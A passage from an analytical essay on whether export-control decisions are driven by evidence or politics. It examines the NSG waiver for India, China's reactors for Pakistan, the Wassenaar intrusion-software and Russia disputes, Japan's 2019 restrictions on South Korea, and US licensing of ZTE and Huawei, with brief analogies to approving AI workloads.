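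The final text, circulated as the IAEA's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), lists seven steps that India had "voluntarily taken". India would continue its existing restraint by maintaining its moratorium on nuclear tests, supporting talks on a treaty to stop making bomb material, and not passing enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that lacked it. As new steps, it would separate its civil plants from its military ones in phases, put the civil ones under safeguards, and sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access. It would also run an effective export-control system and align its lists with the NSG's.

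In return, members could sell India trigger-list and dual-use items for peaceful use in safeguarded civil plants, but had to notify one another of the trigger-list transfers they approved. The statement was "without prejudice to national positions", so no government had to sell India anything.

The exemption gave the objectors few of the firm terms they wanted. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) noted that it did not spell out what would happen after another Indian test. If any member thinks circumstances require it, the members must meet and act under the group's ordinary consultation rule, which allows them to agree to end supplies. Existing guidelines that urged restraint continued to govern sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. In 2011 the group tightened those guidelines to exclude countries outside the NPT, which gave the objectors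 part of what they had sought in 2008.

The consensus rule also protects the exemption now that it exists, and the governments that objected in 2008 can no longer block it alone. Hibbs considers the risk of revocation minimal because every member would have to agree. If India tested again, a single friendly government could preserve the exemption, although every other government could still halt its own sales.

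### Did the exemption bring India in?

Defenders of the exemption argue that the 1992 rule had stopped working on India. Sixteen years of refusals had not opened India's weapons plants to inspectors, and it had tested more devices in 1998. The exemption at least put more civil plants under inspection and committed India to following the suppliers' rules. Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, called the decision a recognition of India's "impeccable non-proliferation credentials" and the end of its isolation.

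Some later events support them. India brought an Additional Protocol into force in 2014, though it was much narrower than the standard model. Between 2016 and 2018 India joined Wassenaar and the groups for missiles and for chemical and biological goods, and in 2023 an Indian ambassador chaired Wassenaar's annual meeting. India still treats export control as a credential. In late 2026 it reviewed export controls jointly with Malaysia, and its foreign ministry presented the review as proof of India's record, according to ETV Bharat's *India, Malaysia Officials Discuss Issues Around Strategic Trade Controls, Emerging Tech* (2026).

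The Arms Control Association, an American campaign group, called the exemption a "nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions" in its *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) and rejected the claim that it brought India into the mainstream. Critics also pointed out that importing fuel for its power reactors would let India keep more of its own scarce uranium for bombs.

The two sides are partly talking about different dangers. India's new commitments make it less likely to pass nuclear technology to others, but they don't limit its own arsenal. Even on exports, the evidence is mixed. An official from an NSG government told Hibbs that "India has been difficult" inside the other groups, though confidentiality rules kept the official from giving details. Western members of the missile group also criticised India for joining Russia in producing an advanced long-range cruise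 missile soon after they supported India's entry.

The strategic motive for the exemption is much better documented than the commercial one. *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, a Pakistani commentary in The News, argues that the suppliers had a significant commercial interest in the sale and that the United States acted on commercial and geopolitical grounds. India did go on to sign cooperation agreements with at least ten NSG suppliers. But none of the twelve new power plants it planned with American and French firms around 2014 had materialised by late 2024. Officials from the supplier countries mainly blamed India's liability law, under which suppliers can face claims after an accident. These disappointing sales weaken the commercial explanation but don't rule it out, because the suppliers may have hoped for more.

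The Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for India is the clearest case in the nuclear record of governments setting aside a rule about risk for the sake of an alliance. The American plan came before India's concessions, and India's usefulness against China has no bearing on what it would do with a reactor. The concessions did reduce some risks, so the exemption was not purely a favour.

### China's reactors for Pakistan

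China reached a similar result for its partner Pakistan without asking for an exemption. It has kept selling nuclear power plants to Pakistan, which is outside the NPT and does not accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. According to Hibbs, China claims that it concluded the supply agreements for all the plants before 1992, and many NSG members object.

The claim rests on the 1992 exception for existing agreements and contracts. When China joined the NSG in 2004, other members understood the exception to cover a second reactor at Chashma, where China had already built one. China later agreed to build two more reactors there, and then larger ones near Karachi. The exception could cover reactors that nobody had designed in the 1980s if "agreement" includes a general promise of cooperation from that decade, but it covers very little of what China has sold since if the word means a contract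 for particular equipment.

The wording could support the Chinese reading, because it mentions agreements as well as contracts and sets no end date. But it also stresses "the importance of making all supplies in conformity" with the new policy, which is hard to reconcile with using the exception for decades. Neither government has published terms that would settle the matter, and the NSG has no court that could demand them. The NSG decides by consensus, so it could not find that China's sales broke the rules unless China agreed.

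Proliferation risk is a reason to treat Pakistan more strictly than India. In 2004 Pakistan confirmed that its leading procurement agent, Abdul Qadeer Khan, had shared enrichment technology with secret programmes in Iran, Libya and North Korea. India has no comparable record. The Chinese-built power reactors, however, are under IAEA safeguards, so the sales do not directly give Pakistan material for weapons. They do remove pressure on Pakistan to open the rest of its nuclear programme to inspection, as the Indian exemption did for India.

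### India's blocked membership

The exemption lets India buy nuclear goods but gives it no say in the group's rules. India and Pakistan both applied to join in 2016, Pakistan with China's encouragement. The members met in Seoul that June and decided only to keep discussing the "technical, legal and political aspects" of admitting countries outside the NPT, as World Nuclear News reported in *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016).

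The membership criteria leave a lot of room for argument. Since 2001, members have considered five factors, including full compliance with the NPT or an equivalent treaty, but a candidate does not have to meet them all. France also set a precedent by helping to found the group while it was outside the NPT. Hibbs warns that the ambiguity, which members wanted for flexibility, could encourage arbitrary decisions.

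India wants the members to judge it on its own record, while China and Pakistan want criteria that would apply to every applicant outside the NPT. China's position sounds more principled, but it also protects Pakistan, its ally. Beijing made clear that it would not approve India without in effect opening the way for Pakistan. The Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi, a former NSG chairman who now heads the IAEA, worked with American officials on criteria that could apply to all future candidates. One government objected on procedural grounds, and others suspected that his proposal favoured India anyway.

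The United States has said that India meets every qualification and that only China's veto keeps it out, according to ThePrint's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a page of Indian news reports. By some accounts, China alone blocked the bid in 2016. But by 2024, participants were telling Hibbs that a number of important suppliers in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific did not want to admit either country yet, though some of them supported India in public. China's veto lets these governments please New Delhi without having to vote for India's admission, so outsiders cannot use public statements to work out who opposes an application.

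Admitting only India or only Pakistan would probably shut the other out for good, because the new member could block its rival's application. The group has made no membership decisions since 2018, and Jordan and Namibia have also applied. India is still gathering support. In June 2026, Slovakia promised a "constructive approach" to India's membership, according to Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms “constructive approach” for India’s Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* (2026).

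### Wassenaar's common lists and national decisions

Wassenaar, unlike CoCom, includes Russia. In 1993 the American and Russian leaders agreed to remove obstacles to Russia's access to the world market in high technology, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. In December 1995 governments agreed to establish Wassenaar, and in July 1996 they adopted its founding rules. It now has 42 members, not including China.

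Wassenaar members keep one list of munitions and another of dual-use items, and they change both by consensus. Under the founding rules, the arrangement may not target any state or group of states, and each government alone decides whether to allow a sale. Governments may therefore agree that a certain laser needs a licence and still treat the same buyer differently.

Wassenaar members tell each other about the export licenses they refuse. A member reports each refusal to sell a more sensitive dual-use item to a non-member within 60 days, and reports refusals of less sensitive items as totals twice a year. Suppose Germany refuses to license the sale of a sensitive laser to a firm in the Gulf, and the firm then orders it from an Italian company. Italy may license the sale, but if Germany refused an essentially identical one within the past three years, Italy must tell the other members within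 60 days of its approval. If the laser were on the NSG's dual-use list, Italy would have to consult Germany before approving the sale.

Other governments learn of undercutting through the Wassenaar notice only after it has happened, and the public never sees the notice. Members can rely only on embarrassment to stop a rival from making a sale they have refused. If national bodies approved AI workloads on these terms, a developer refused in one country could apply in another, and the first country's body would learn of the approval only once the job was running.

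### The intrusion-software mistake

Some of Wassenaar's worst decisions have had nothing to do with politics. In December 2013 its members agreed to control systems for producing and operating "intrusion software", meaning programs that evade a device's defences to take data from it or change how it runs. Companies had been selling such tools to governments that used them to spy on dissidents. The members were concerned about how buyers would use the product, which is a proper ground for requiring a licence.

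The members tried to spare ordinary researchers by leaving the intrusion software itself uncontrolled. They controlled the equipment and software used to create, deliver or direct it, and the technology used to develop it. But defenders use much the same methods as attackers. To show a manufacturer that its product has a flaw, a researcher often writes a program that exploits the flaw and explains how it works. If the manufacturer was abroad, sending it that explanation could count as exporting controlled technology.

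The problem became obvious in May 2015, when BIS proposed American rules to carry out the decision. BIS received more than 200 comments, many from security companies and researchers who said they would need licences for routine work and for urgent work during an attack. HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the legal difficulties. BIS shelved its proposal, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate the text.

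Wassenaar members did not agree on the main changes to the intrusion software controls until December 2017. The revised controls exempt vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response, and focus more narrowly on tools that command and control intrusion software. BIS issued its own version only in 2021.

This case shows none of the signs of politicization. No government traded the control for a concession, and members corrected the wording after new evidence that it covered the wrong people. The mistake was slow to fix because the Americans needed every member's agreement to change a text they had accepted themselves. Rules for AI workloads would also have to describe dangerous programs without describing useful ones, and even an honest reviewing body could do a lot of damage if it worked from a bad definition.

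### Japan's licences for South Korea

In July 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports of hydrogen fluoride, photoresists and fluorinated polyimides to South Korea. Exporters could previously ship these chemicals under bulk licences. South Korean firms needed them to make chips and display screens, and Japanese companies dominated the supply. In August Japan also removed South Korea from its list of countries eligible for simplified licensing.

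Japan's government said it was correcting a security weakness. According to its trade ministry, Japanese and South Korean officials had not held their regular talks on export controls for three years, South Korea's controls on unlisted goods with military uses were inadequate, and there had been unspecified "inappropriate" cases. The ministry denied any retaliation and said it was ending a preference and had not banned anything.

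South Korea's government saw Japan's tighter export controls as punishment for a court ruling. In October 2018, South Korea's Supreme Court had ordered Nippon Steel to compensate Koreans whom the company had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan maintained that a 1965 treaty had settled all such claims. In September 2019, South Korea complained to the World Trade Organization and downgraded Japan on its own export list.

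Within a week of the announcement, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe weakened his ministry's denial by arguing publicly that a country breaking its promises over wartime labour would naturally be expected to break its promises on trade controls too. The labour dispute was poor evidence about where a shipment of hydrogen fluoride would go, although a defender of the policy could argue that trust is relevant to a licence because officials have to believe what a buyer's government tells them.

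Later events help to distinguish the two accounts. In 2020 South Korea amended its law to strengthen the controls that Japan had criticised, added staff and said it had dealt with every stated concern. Talks between export-control officials had also resumed, but Japan kept the restrictions. On 6 March 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol's government announced that a South Korean foundation would compensate the forced labourers. Ten days later, at a summit in Tokyo, Japan agreed to lift the restrictions on the three chemicals. South Korea withdrew its trade complaint, and by that July each country had restored the other to its preferred list.

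Japan's ministry said it made the change because it had confirmed improvements in South Korea's system. Those improvements were real, but the main ones were almost three years old, while the compensation plan was ten days old. The original security concerns may also have been genuine, but they explain why the restrictions began much better than why they lasted until a diplomatic settlement.

Japan did all this within the rules. The international groups had already agreed that the three chemicals needed licences, and they let Japan decide how strictly to treat each destination. Japan still granted licences, the first in August 2019, so South Korea's factories kept running. But any later application could take months or fail, and that uncertainty put pressure on South Korea. Both countries belonged to all four groups, but membership gave South Korea no way to make Japan justify its actions.

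### Russia and the parallel lists

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the argument in Wassenaar has shifted to what the control lists should include. In a January 2024 policy paper, the European Commission referred to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The meetings are confidential, and the reports come from governments in open conflict with Moscow, so outsiders can't check which proposals Russia opposed or what reasons it gave.

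Russia has an obvious reason to object to new controls, whatever it thinks of the items. EU sanctions ban the sale to Russia of anything on the EU's dual-use list, with some exceptions, and that list largely copies what the international groups agree. If Russia accepted a new Wassenaar control on chips, it would help extend an embargo against itself. Objecting for that reason would be political under almost any definition, but Western governments were the ones who tied the sanctions to the common list.

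Russia has not halted the arrangement. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) reported only that "work progressed" on the lists, but the corresponding statements for 2023 and 2024 described them as "updated and improved". These are diplomatic summaries that all members could accept, and they do not mention what failed.

In January 2024, American and European officials discussed excluding Russia from the Wassenaar Arrangement or carrying on without it. WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) reported the talks based on an analysis by a Washington think tank, which called the idea "Wassenaar minus one". The Arrangement makes decisions by consensus, so Russia could presumably block a formal expulsion.

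Governments instead adopted matching controls at home. Japan began licensing 23 kinds of chip-making equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands tightened its rules on lithography machines that September. In September 2024 the United States added controls on quantum computers and advanced chip-making, and dropped the licence requirement for many exports to countries with equivalent rules. Russia's veto only partly explains why these governments acted outside Wassenaar. The Japanese and Dutch measures followed American lobbying over China, and the 42 members would probably not all have agreed to them even if Russia had left.

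The EU had a legal difficulty because its list may reflect only commitments that member states have accepted under the international groups or treaties. The Commission's solution was for member states to confirm these commitments among themselves, which they did in May 2025. In September, the Commission added quantum computers and very powerful chips to the list. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), citing a European Parliament briefing, described the update as a way to sidestep Moscow's veto. Member states accepted more commitments in April 2026, and the EU published the next list on 19 November.

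That list shows what each route produced. Its metric for chips is total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation.

| Item | Change in the EU list of November 2026 | Who agreed it |
|---|---|---|
| Most single-mode industrial lasers in one infrared band | Licence needed above 2 kW, up from 1 kW | The international groups |
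| Rechargeable battery cells | Licence needed above 500 Wh/kg, up from 350 | The international groups |
| Machines that build DNA and RNA | Licence needed above 500 bases, down from 1,500 | The Australia Group, for chemical and biological goods |
| Data-centre chips | Licence needed from TPP 1,600 if computing density is high enough; previously 6,000 | EU member states |
| Equipment for extreme-ultraviolet chip-making | Four new types need a licence | EU member states |

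Governments could still relax old controls by consensus. The Australia Group, which does not include Russia, also tightened one. The new restrictions on chips were made outside the consensus process. One year's list is weak evidence, but it is what we would expect if Russia were blocking new controls on strategic technologies and letting routine changes through.

The parallel controls are still described as Wassenaar controls. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, reporting the Commission's account, describes the extra items as commitments that member states accepted "within the Wassenaar Arrangement". South Korea added advanced chips and chip-making equipment to its control list in September 2026, and the law firm Yulchon's *Korea's Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026) attributes the additions to updates that the four international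 groups adopted. The National Law Review places the EU's chip controls outside the groups' decisions, so the Korean attribution probably overstates the groups' role in the chip controls. An exporter who reads only the official description could easily think that all 42 Wassenaar members had agreed.

A small set of allies can avoid the veto and act faster, but it can also write rules that suit its members, with no other country present to object. Countries outside the group have less reason to regard the lists as a neutral judgement about danger, and their chip makers have no duty to follow them.

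The latest Wassenaar meeting with published results took place in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), members updated control-list entries for lasers, cameras and seabed surveying equipment, and removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance. The statement mentions no new controls on AI chips or quantum computers. Russia was still a member. The next meeting was due in Vienna in December 2026.

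## ZTE and Huawei: changing licence decisions, 2018–2024

American officials could cut off two Chinese telecoms companies, ZTE and Huawei, from American technology without any other government's agreement. Between 2018 and 2024 they changed course on both. Their reasons are better documented than usual, with evidence including published orders, a president's tweets, and confidential licensing figures that Congress released in 2021.

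### ZTE breaks its settlement

ZTE makes phones and network equipment in Shenzhen. From 2010 to 2016 it conspired to build telecoms networks in Iran with American equipment, and it also made 283 illegal shipments to North Korea, according to the Commerce Department's *Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty* (2017). BIS and other agencies began investigating in 2012. In early 2016 a team of 13 ZTE employees was still destroying records of the Iranian business and deleting its emails every night.

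In March 2017 ZTE admitted the violations and agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion, of which $892 million was due at once. BIS suspended the other $300 million and a denial order for seven years, but could activate them if ZTE lied or broke the rules again. A denial order is harsher than an Entity List entry because it cuts a company off from American goods instead of making its suppliers apply for licences.

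ZTE had told the US government that it had punished, or soon would punish, 39 employees for their part in the scheme. In February 2018 BIS asked for details of their pay and bonuses. ZTE then admitted that it had never sent the promised letters of reprimand, and that all but one of the employees in question had received their 2016 bonuses. BIS gave the company a chance to respond, then activated the denial order on 15 April. In the order, published in the Federal Register, BIS reasoned that a further $300 million penalty was unlikely to make ZTE tell the truth, since the $892 million penalty had not.

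In a statement carried by TelecomTV, ZTE protested that it had spent more than $50 million on export compliance in 2017 and had handed over 132,000 pages of documents. Within weeks it announced it was shutting down.

The April 2018 denial order against ZTE doesn't look political, even though the United States was already in a trade dispute with China. BIS followed its procedure, published its reasons, and based the order on lies that ZTE had admitted telling.

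### Trump reverses the ZTE ban

In *Tweets of May 13, 2018*, Trump (2018) announced that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business fast. "Too many jobs in China lost," he wrote, and added that the Commerce Department had its instructions. The White House then said Trump expected Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross to use his "independent judgment", according to WSVN's *President Trump says he’s working with China to save ZTE*.

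The next day Trump pointed out that ZTE bought many of its parts from American companies, an economic argument that officials may legitimately weigh. But in the same tweet, quoted in Good Authority's *China’s ZTE has long been on Washington’s radar*, he linked the case to the trade deal he was negotiating and to his personal relationship with Xi. Two days later he wrote that nothing had happened with ZTE "except as it pertains to the larger trade deal" (Trump 2018, *Tweets of May 16, 2018*).

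The Wall Street Journal, quoted by WBUR (2018), reported that the first tweet surprised many in Trump's inner circle and that the departments had not discussed the policy beforehand. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin, who was leading the trade talks with China, was the key figure in the ZTE discussions. The two governments were discussing ZTE together with tariffs on farm goods.

BIS approved a new settlement on 8 June. According to the Commerce Department (2018), ZTE had to:

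- pay a $1 billion penalty and put another $400 million in escrow, on top of the $892 million it had already paid
- replace its whole board and senior leadership
- accept, for ten years, a team of compliance coordinators chosen by BIS and answerable to it
- accept a new suspended denial order, also for ten years.

Commerce lifted the ban in July, after ZTE deposited the escrow money. "We still retain the power to shut them down again," Ross said on television (Fortune, 2018).

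Trump promised to get ZTE back into business before anyone had agreed the terms of the settlement, so those terms can't explain his decision. Nothing had happened in the four weeks since the denial order to make ZTE more trustworthy, and he bypassed the departments and openly tied the decision to trade. The best defence of the settlement is that it may still have left the United States safer than the ban would have, because monitors inside ZTE could catch violations much sooner than investigators had before, and the new managers had not run the old scheme. The $1.4 billion was also a penalty for violations ZTE had admitted, not a fee for permission.

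Trump got little in return for granting ZTE relief, which China had demanded in the talks of May and June. By 20 July the talks had broken down and the United States had put tariffs on $34 billion of Chinese goods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress to leave Trump's deal with China's ZTE untouched* (2018).

The Senate tried to overturn the deal, voting 85–10 for a defence bill that would have restored the penalties, as Good Morning America's *Senate votes overwhelmingly to reverse White House deal with Chinese telecom ZTE* reported. The White House objected, and House and Senate negotiators dropped the provision in July. Senator Marco Rubio, a Republican who wanted to keep the ban, complained that his colleagues "had to cave" on ZTE to get a law that strengthened the screening of foreign investment. If he was right, Congress also bargained over ZTE, though in return for another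 security measure.

John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser at the time, later wrote that Trump saw such cases as a chance to make personal gestures to Xi, according to Capacity Media's *Re-election in 2020 shaped Trump’s response to Huawei and ZTE*. Bolton had fallen out with Trump by then, but Trump's tweets support this claim. Good Authority's *Bolton alleges that Trump helped out China’s leader on ZTE* found no evidence that Trump had traded ZTE for a personal political advantage. It warned instead that other governments would now expect to bargain over American law enforcement.

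### Huawei joins the Entity List

BIS put Huawei, then the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment, on the Entity List on 16 May 2019, together with 68 affiliates in 26 countries and territories. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury Departments made the decision. It can add a company by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cited a 13-count federal indictment accusing Huawei of supplying Iran with American goods, technology and banking services without a licence, and of deceiving the government about it. The rule required a licence to supply Huawei with any item under the bureau's jurisdiction and set a presumption of denial.

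BIS had a proper basis for listing Huawei, because a detailed indictment is reasonable evidence about a buyer. But prosecutors published the indictment in January 2019, and BIS acted in May, less than a week after trade talks stalled and Trump raised tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods. The Commerce Department (2019) said in its announcement that the President supported the listing. The trade dispute explains the timing better than it explains the listing itself.

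Evidence of wrongdoing alone also doesn't easily explain why officials treated the two companies differently. ZTE admitted 380 violations and lied during its probation, but regained its suppliers within three months. Huawei, which had so far only been accused, stayed on the list. Officials had a separate reason to worry more about Huawei, because they feared its equipment could let Beijing spy on foreign networks.

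### Temporary licences and the Osaka promise

Four days after the listing, BIS issued a 90-day temporary general licence, which let suppliers carry out certain transactions with Huawei, such as maintaining existing networks and phones, without applying individually (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2019). BIS renewed it five times, until August 2020. Some small rural American carriers ran on Huawei equipment and needed time to replace it, which is enough to explain the renewals. BIS was not relaxing its restrictions on Huawei generally, since it listed 46 more affiliates when it first renewed the licence in August 2019 (Bureau of Industry and Security).

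Trump's promise at the Osaka summit is harder to defend. On 29 June 2019, after meeting Xi, he announced that American companies could sell to Huawei if the sales posed no great national security problem. The two leaders had just agreed to restart trade talks, Trump had put off new tariffs, and he expected China to buy more American farm goods. No one had published any new evidence about Huawei in the six weeks since BIS listed it.

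Bolton wrote in his memoir that Xi personally asked Trump for relief for ZTE and Huawei during trade talks and suggested that he would owe Trump a favour (Zheng, South China Morning Post). Bolton also claimed that Trump offered in 2019 to reverse the criminal prosecution of Huawei if this would help the trade deal. The US trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, called one of Bolton's claims "absolutely untrue", but he was denying that Trump had asked Xi for help with his re-election (Fortune, 2020). The prosecution of Huawei continued, so any such offer was never carried out.

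Commerce interpreted the Osaka promise narrowly. Ross said in July that Huawei would stay on the list and that suppliers could get licences only for sales that posed no threat to national security. The department began approving some applications that November. One export consultant quoted in *Feds begin approving some export licenses for Huawei* said "it could be paper clips", because nobody outside knew what the licences covered.

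Trump had tied the promise to trade talks and reversed the direction of policy without new evidence, and both are signs of politicization. The officials who carried out the promise seem to have applied a more ordinary test of how much harm a particular item could do. That limited the damage but left suppliers with two policies. The published rule presumed denial for everything, while BIS later described the policy officials set for Huawei in 2019 and 2020 as case-by-case review.

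### Reaching Huawei's foreign suppliers

Suppliers soon found gaps in the Entity List restrictions on Huawei. The American chip maker Micron stopped shipping to Huawei in May 2019, decided that some of its products fell outside the rules, and resumed part of its sales within weeks. Huawei could also design its own chips and have them made in Taiwan, because a chip made abroad usually needed no American licence.

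BIS closed these gaps by widening the foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to certain goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. In May 2020 it began to require licences for chips made to Huawei's designs on American machines. A company such as Taiwan's MediaTek could still sell Huawei a standard chip that MediaTek had designed. In August BIS extended the rule to such chips and to other foreign products made with American technology, if Huawei was a party to the sale or would use the product in its own goods.

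The August rule required licences even for some goods that Huawei would never receive. *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024), by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives the example of an American company that sells test equipment to a foreign factory. The company needed a licence if it knew that the factory would use the equipment to make parts for Huawei. BIS also ended up reviewing applications for exercise machines and office furniture.

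Huawei stockpiled chips before the rules took full effect. Its main chip manufacturer, TSMC, stopped taking its orders in May 2020 and stopped shipping in September. That November Huawei sold Honor, its budget phone brand, which could then buy parts without the restrictions on Huawei. Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021.

In 2020 BIS imposed its toughest measure yet on Huawei, even though the United States and China had signed a trade deal in January and Washington was waiting for China to make the purchases it had promised. This suggests that trade talks did not drive every decision on Huawei. Relations had worsened during the pandemic and Trump was campaigning as a critic of China, so politics may have made the rules easier to adopt. But the existing controls also had a real gap, and there was no sign that officials were seeking a concession.

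### Old phone chips and the refusals of January 2021

With the August rule, officials also clarified that they would review licences for sales to 4G and older networks case by case and keep the presumption of denial for 5G. Intel and Qualcomm both received licences in 2020, but Qualcomm could sell only 4G chips, according to *Qualcomm and Intel can't sell chips to Huawei anymore, report claims*. Huawei kept paying to use Qualcomm's 5G patents under a separate agreement.

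The line between 4G and 5G made some sense as a measure of risk, because Washington's main concern was Huawei's lead in 5G networks and an older phone chip did little to strengthen it. Licensing 4G chips also let American companies keep some of their sales. Both security and commercial interests supported drawing the line there, so the licences are weak evidence of which mattered more.

In mid-January 2021, days before Trump left office, Commerce told suppliers, including Intel, that it was revoking some Huawei licences and intended to refuse many pending applications. It published no new evidence about Huawei. The obvious political explanation is that outgoing officials wanted to constrain their successors. Intent-to-deny letters gave them a way to do so, because the 20 days suppliers had to respond would run into President Biden's term. A lawyer quoted in the trade press had said, when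 discussing Huawei's earlier licences, that BIS rarely approves a sale after such a letter unless it learns something new.

A less suspicious explanation is that many applications had been waiting for months, and officials may simply have finished deciding which products could support 5G. Even if Trump's officials were trying to trap the next administration, Biden's officials mostly agreed with the policy. They did not undo it, and that March they added new limits on Huawei's suppliers.

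### What the 2021 figures counted

In October 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to release confidential licensing figures for Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip maker, at the request of Michael McCaul, the committee's senior Republican. The figures covered 9 November 2020 to 20 April 2021. BIS had added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020 over fears that the company could divert technology to military users. The figures below come from *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC*, a summary by the law firm Foley Hoag.

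| Outcome | Huawei: applications | Huawei: value | SMIC: applications | SMIC: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 113 | $61.4 billion | 188 | $41.9 billion |
| Returned without action | 48 | $29.8 billion | 17 | $1.2 billion |
| Denied | 2 | $57.4 million | 1 | $57.4 million |

The stated total for Huawei was 169 applications, but these outcomes add up to 163. Foley Hoag gives approval rates of 69% for Huawei and 91% for SMIC.

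Rubio blamed Biden for the approvals, although Trump was president for more than two of the five months and Biden had kept his licensing policies. Reuters had earlier reported that Trump's officials approved $87 billion in Huawei licences after the listing. *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods* (Freifeld and Alper, 2021) quoted the Commerce Department's complaint that an "arbitrary snapshot" risked politicizing the process. An unnamed former Trump official agreed that the period was too short to give an accurate picture.

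The large totals are the value of goods that suppliers were allowed to ship, which can be much higher than the value they shipped. Suppose a supplier gets a licence for $1 billion of touchscreen parts. That amount is based on the supplier's own estimate of future sales, and is the most it can ship over the life of the licence, normally four years. If Huawei buys only $200 million of parts, the statistics still record $1 billion, all in the month of approval. Commerce said that suppliers used only about half of all licences.

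Some of the goods never went to the listed company. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) that a supplier needs a licence even when the listed company is only an intermediary. The foreign direct product rule also raised the totals by bringing in foreign-made consumer goods. Of the 113 Huawei approvals, 80 covered items that needed a licence only because Huawei was on the list.

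Nearly half of the less sensitive items for the two companies were semiconductors, according to Foley Hoag, so the term "non-sensitive" can make the items sound more harmless than they were.

The low number of denials is misleading for a different reason. The table shows only two for Huawei, although the period included the intent-to-deny letters of January 2021. According to the law firm Barnes Richardson, BIS explained that the figures left out pending applications it was set to deny. Other applications that BIS would have denied may have been counted as returned. BIS returns an application if, for example, documents are missing or the applicant asks for it back (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Licensing Data Report Breakdown for PRC Companies on the Entity List*, 2023), and Foley Hoag suspected that some suppliers withdrew theirs when they saw that BIS was opposed.

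If analysts leave out the returned applications, the approval rate rises above 98% for both companies. *BIS Best Data Practices*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that excluding such data can skew the rate. Suppliers also tend not to apply for sales that they expect BIS to refuse, so the approval rate can be high even when the policy is strict.

Over the longer period from 2018 to 2023, however, BIS and the other departments approved 67% of the applications involving Chinese companies on the Entity List, but only 38% by value ($335 billion of $880 billion). These figures cover many companies besides Huawei, and BIS published them to defend itself, but they still make it hard to argue that licensing was a formality.

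McCaul had a stronger case on SMIC. BIS had reserved its strictest treatment for tools "uniquely capable" of making advanced chips, those at 10 nanometres or below. Few tools qualified, because many can make both older and newer chips. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (2024), he recalled warning that the wording might restrict very little. SMIC later made more advanced chips than the rule was supposed to allow. Commercial pressure may have shaped the wording, but a badly written technical criterion would have had the same result.

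### The 2024 revocations

By early 2023 even the committee that oversaw BIS was unsure what the Huawei policy was. McCaul, now its chairman, wrote to ask whether and when the administration had stopped issuing new licences, noting that he had found nothing about it in the Federal Register (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023). He also argued that officials were refusing few, if any, applications and that the policy needed to be much stricter.

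In August 2023, Huawei released a 5G phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC. In April 2024, it launched its first AI laptop, which used Intel's latest Core Ultra 9 processor, according to TechNode's *US revokes licenses for chip shipments to Huawei, impacting Intel and Qualcomm* (2024). Republicans in Congress objected that the Commerce Department had let Intel supply the processor.

On 7 May 2024 Commerce revoked, with immediate effect, the licences that let Intel and Qualcomm sell laptop and phone chips to Huawei (Alper, Potkin and Shepardson, 2024, *US revokes Intel, Qualcomm's export licenses to sell to China's Huawei*). Both companies confirmed the decision in filings to investors (Clarke, *Intel, Qualcomm confirm immediate US ban on chip sales to Huawei*), and Intel warned that its quarterly revenue would fall below the middle of its forecast range. BIS later disclosed that it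 had revoked eight Huawei licences since the start of the year, but did not name the companies (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

Commerce's spokesperson gave only a general reason for revoking the licences, citing a "constantly changing threat environment and technological landscape" (SiliconANGLE's *US revokes export licenses that allowed Intel and Qualcomm to sell chips*, 2024). McCaul was more specific, saying the decision was key to stopping China from developing advanced AI (ArcaMax's *US revokes Intel, Qualcomm licenses to sell chips to Huawei*).

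That argument is weak when applied to a 4G phone chip. Alexis Serfaty, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, thought that consumer chips for phones and computers were hardly a threat to American security, according to GZERO Media's *US revokes permission to sell chips to Huawei*. Huawei's new phone had also made Qualcomm's older chips less important to the company. The argument is a little stronger for Intel's processors, which were much more capable than the laptop chips of 2020, when Intel received its licence. But people train advanced AI on large numbers of data-centre chips, for which a laptop processor is a poor substitute.

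Pressure from Congress fits the timing of the revocations better than trade bargaining does, since it was an election year and neither party wanted to look soft on China. Washington was not seeking a trade concession from Beijing that would explain the decision, and a week later Biden raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors. Commerce may have brought the cutoff forward by only a few months, because licences from 2020 with the usual four-year term would have expired by the end of 2024 anyway.

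### Evidence or bargaining?

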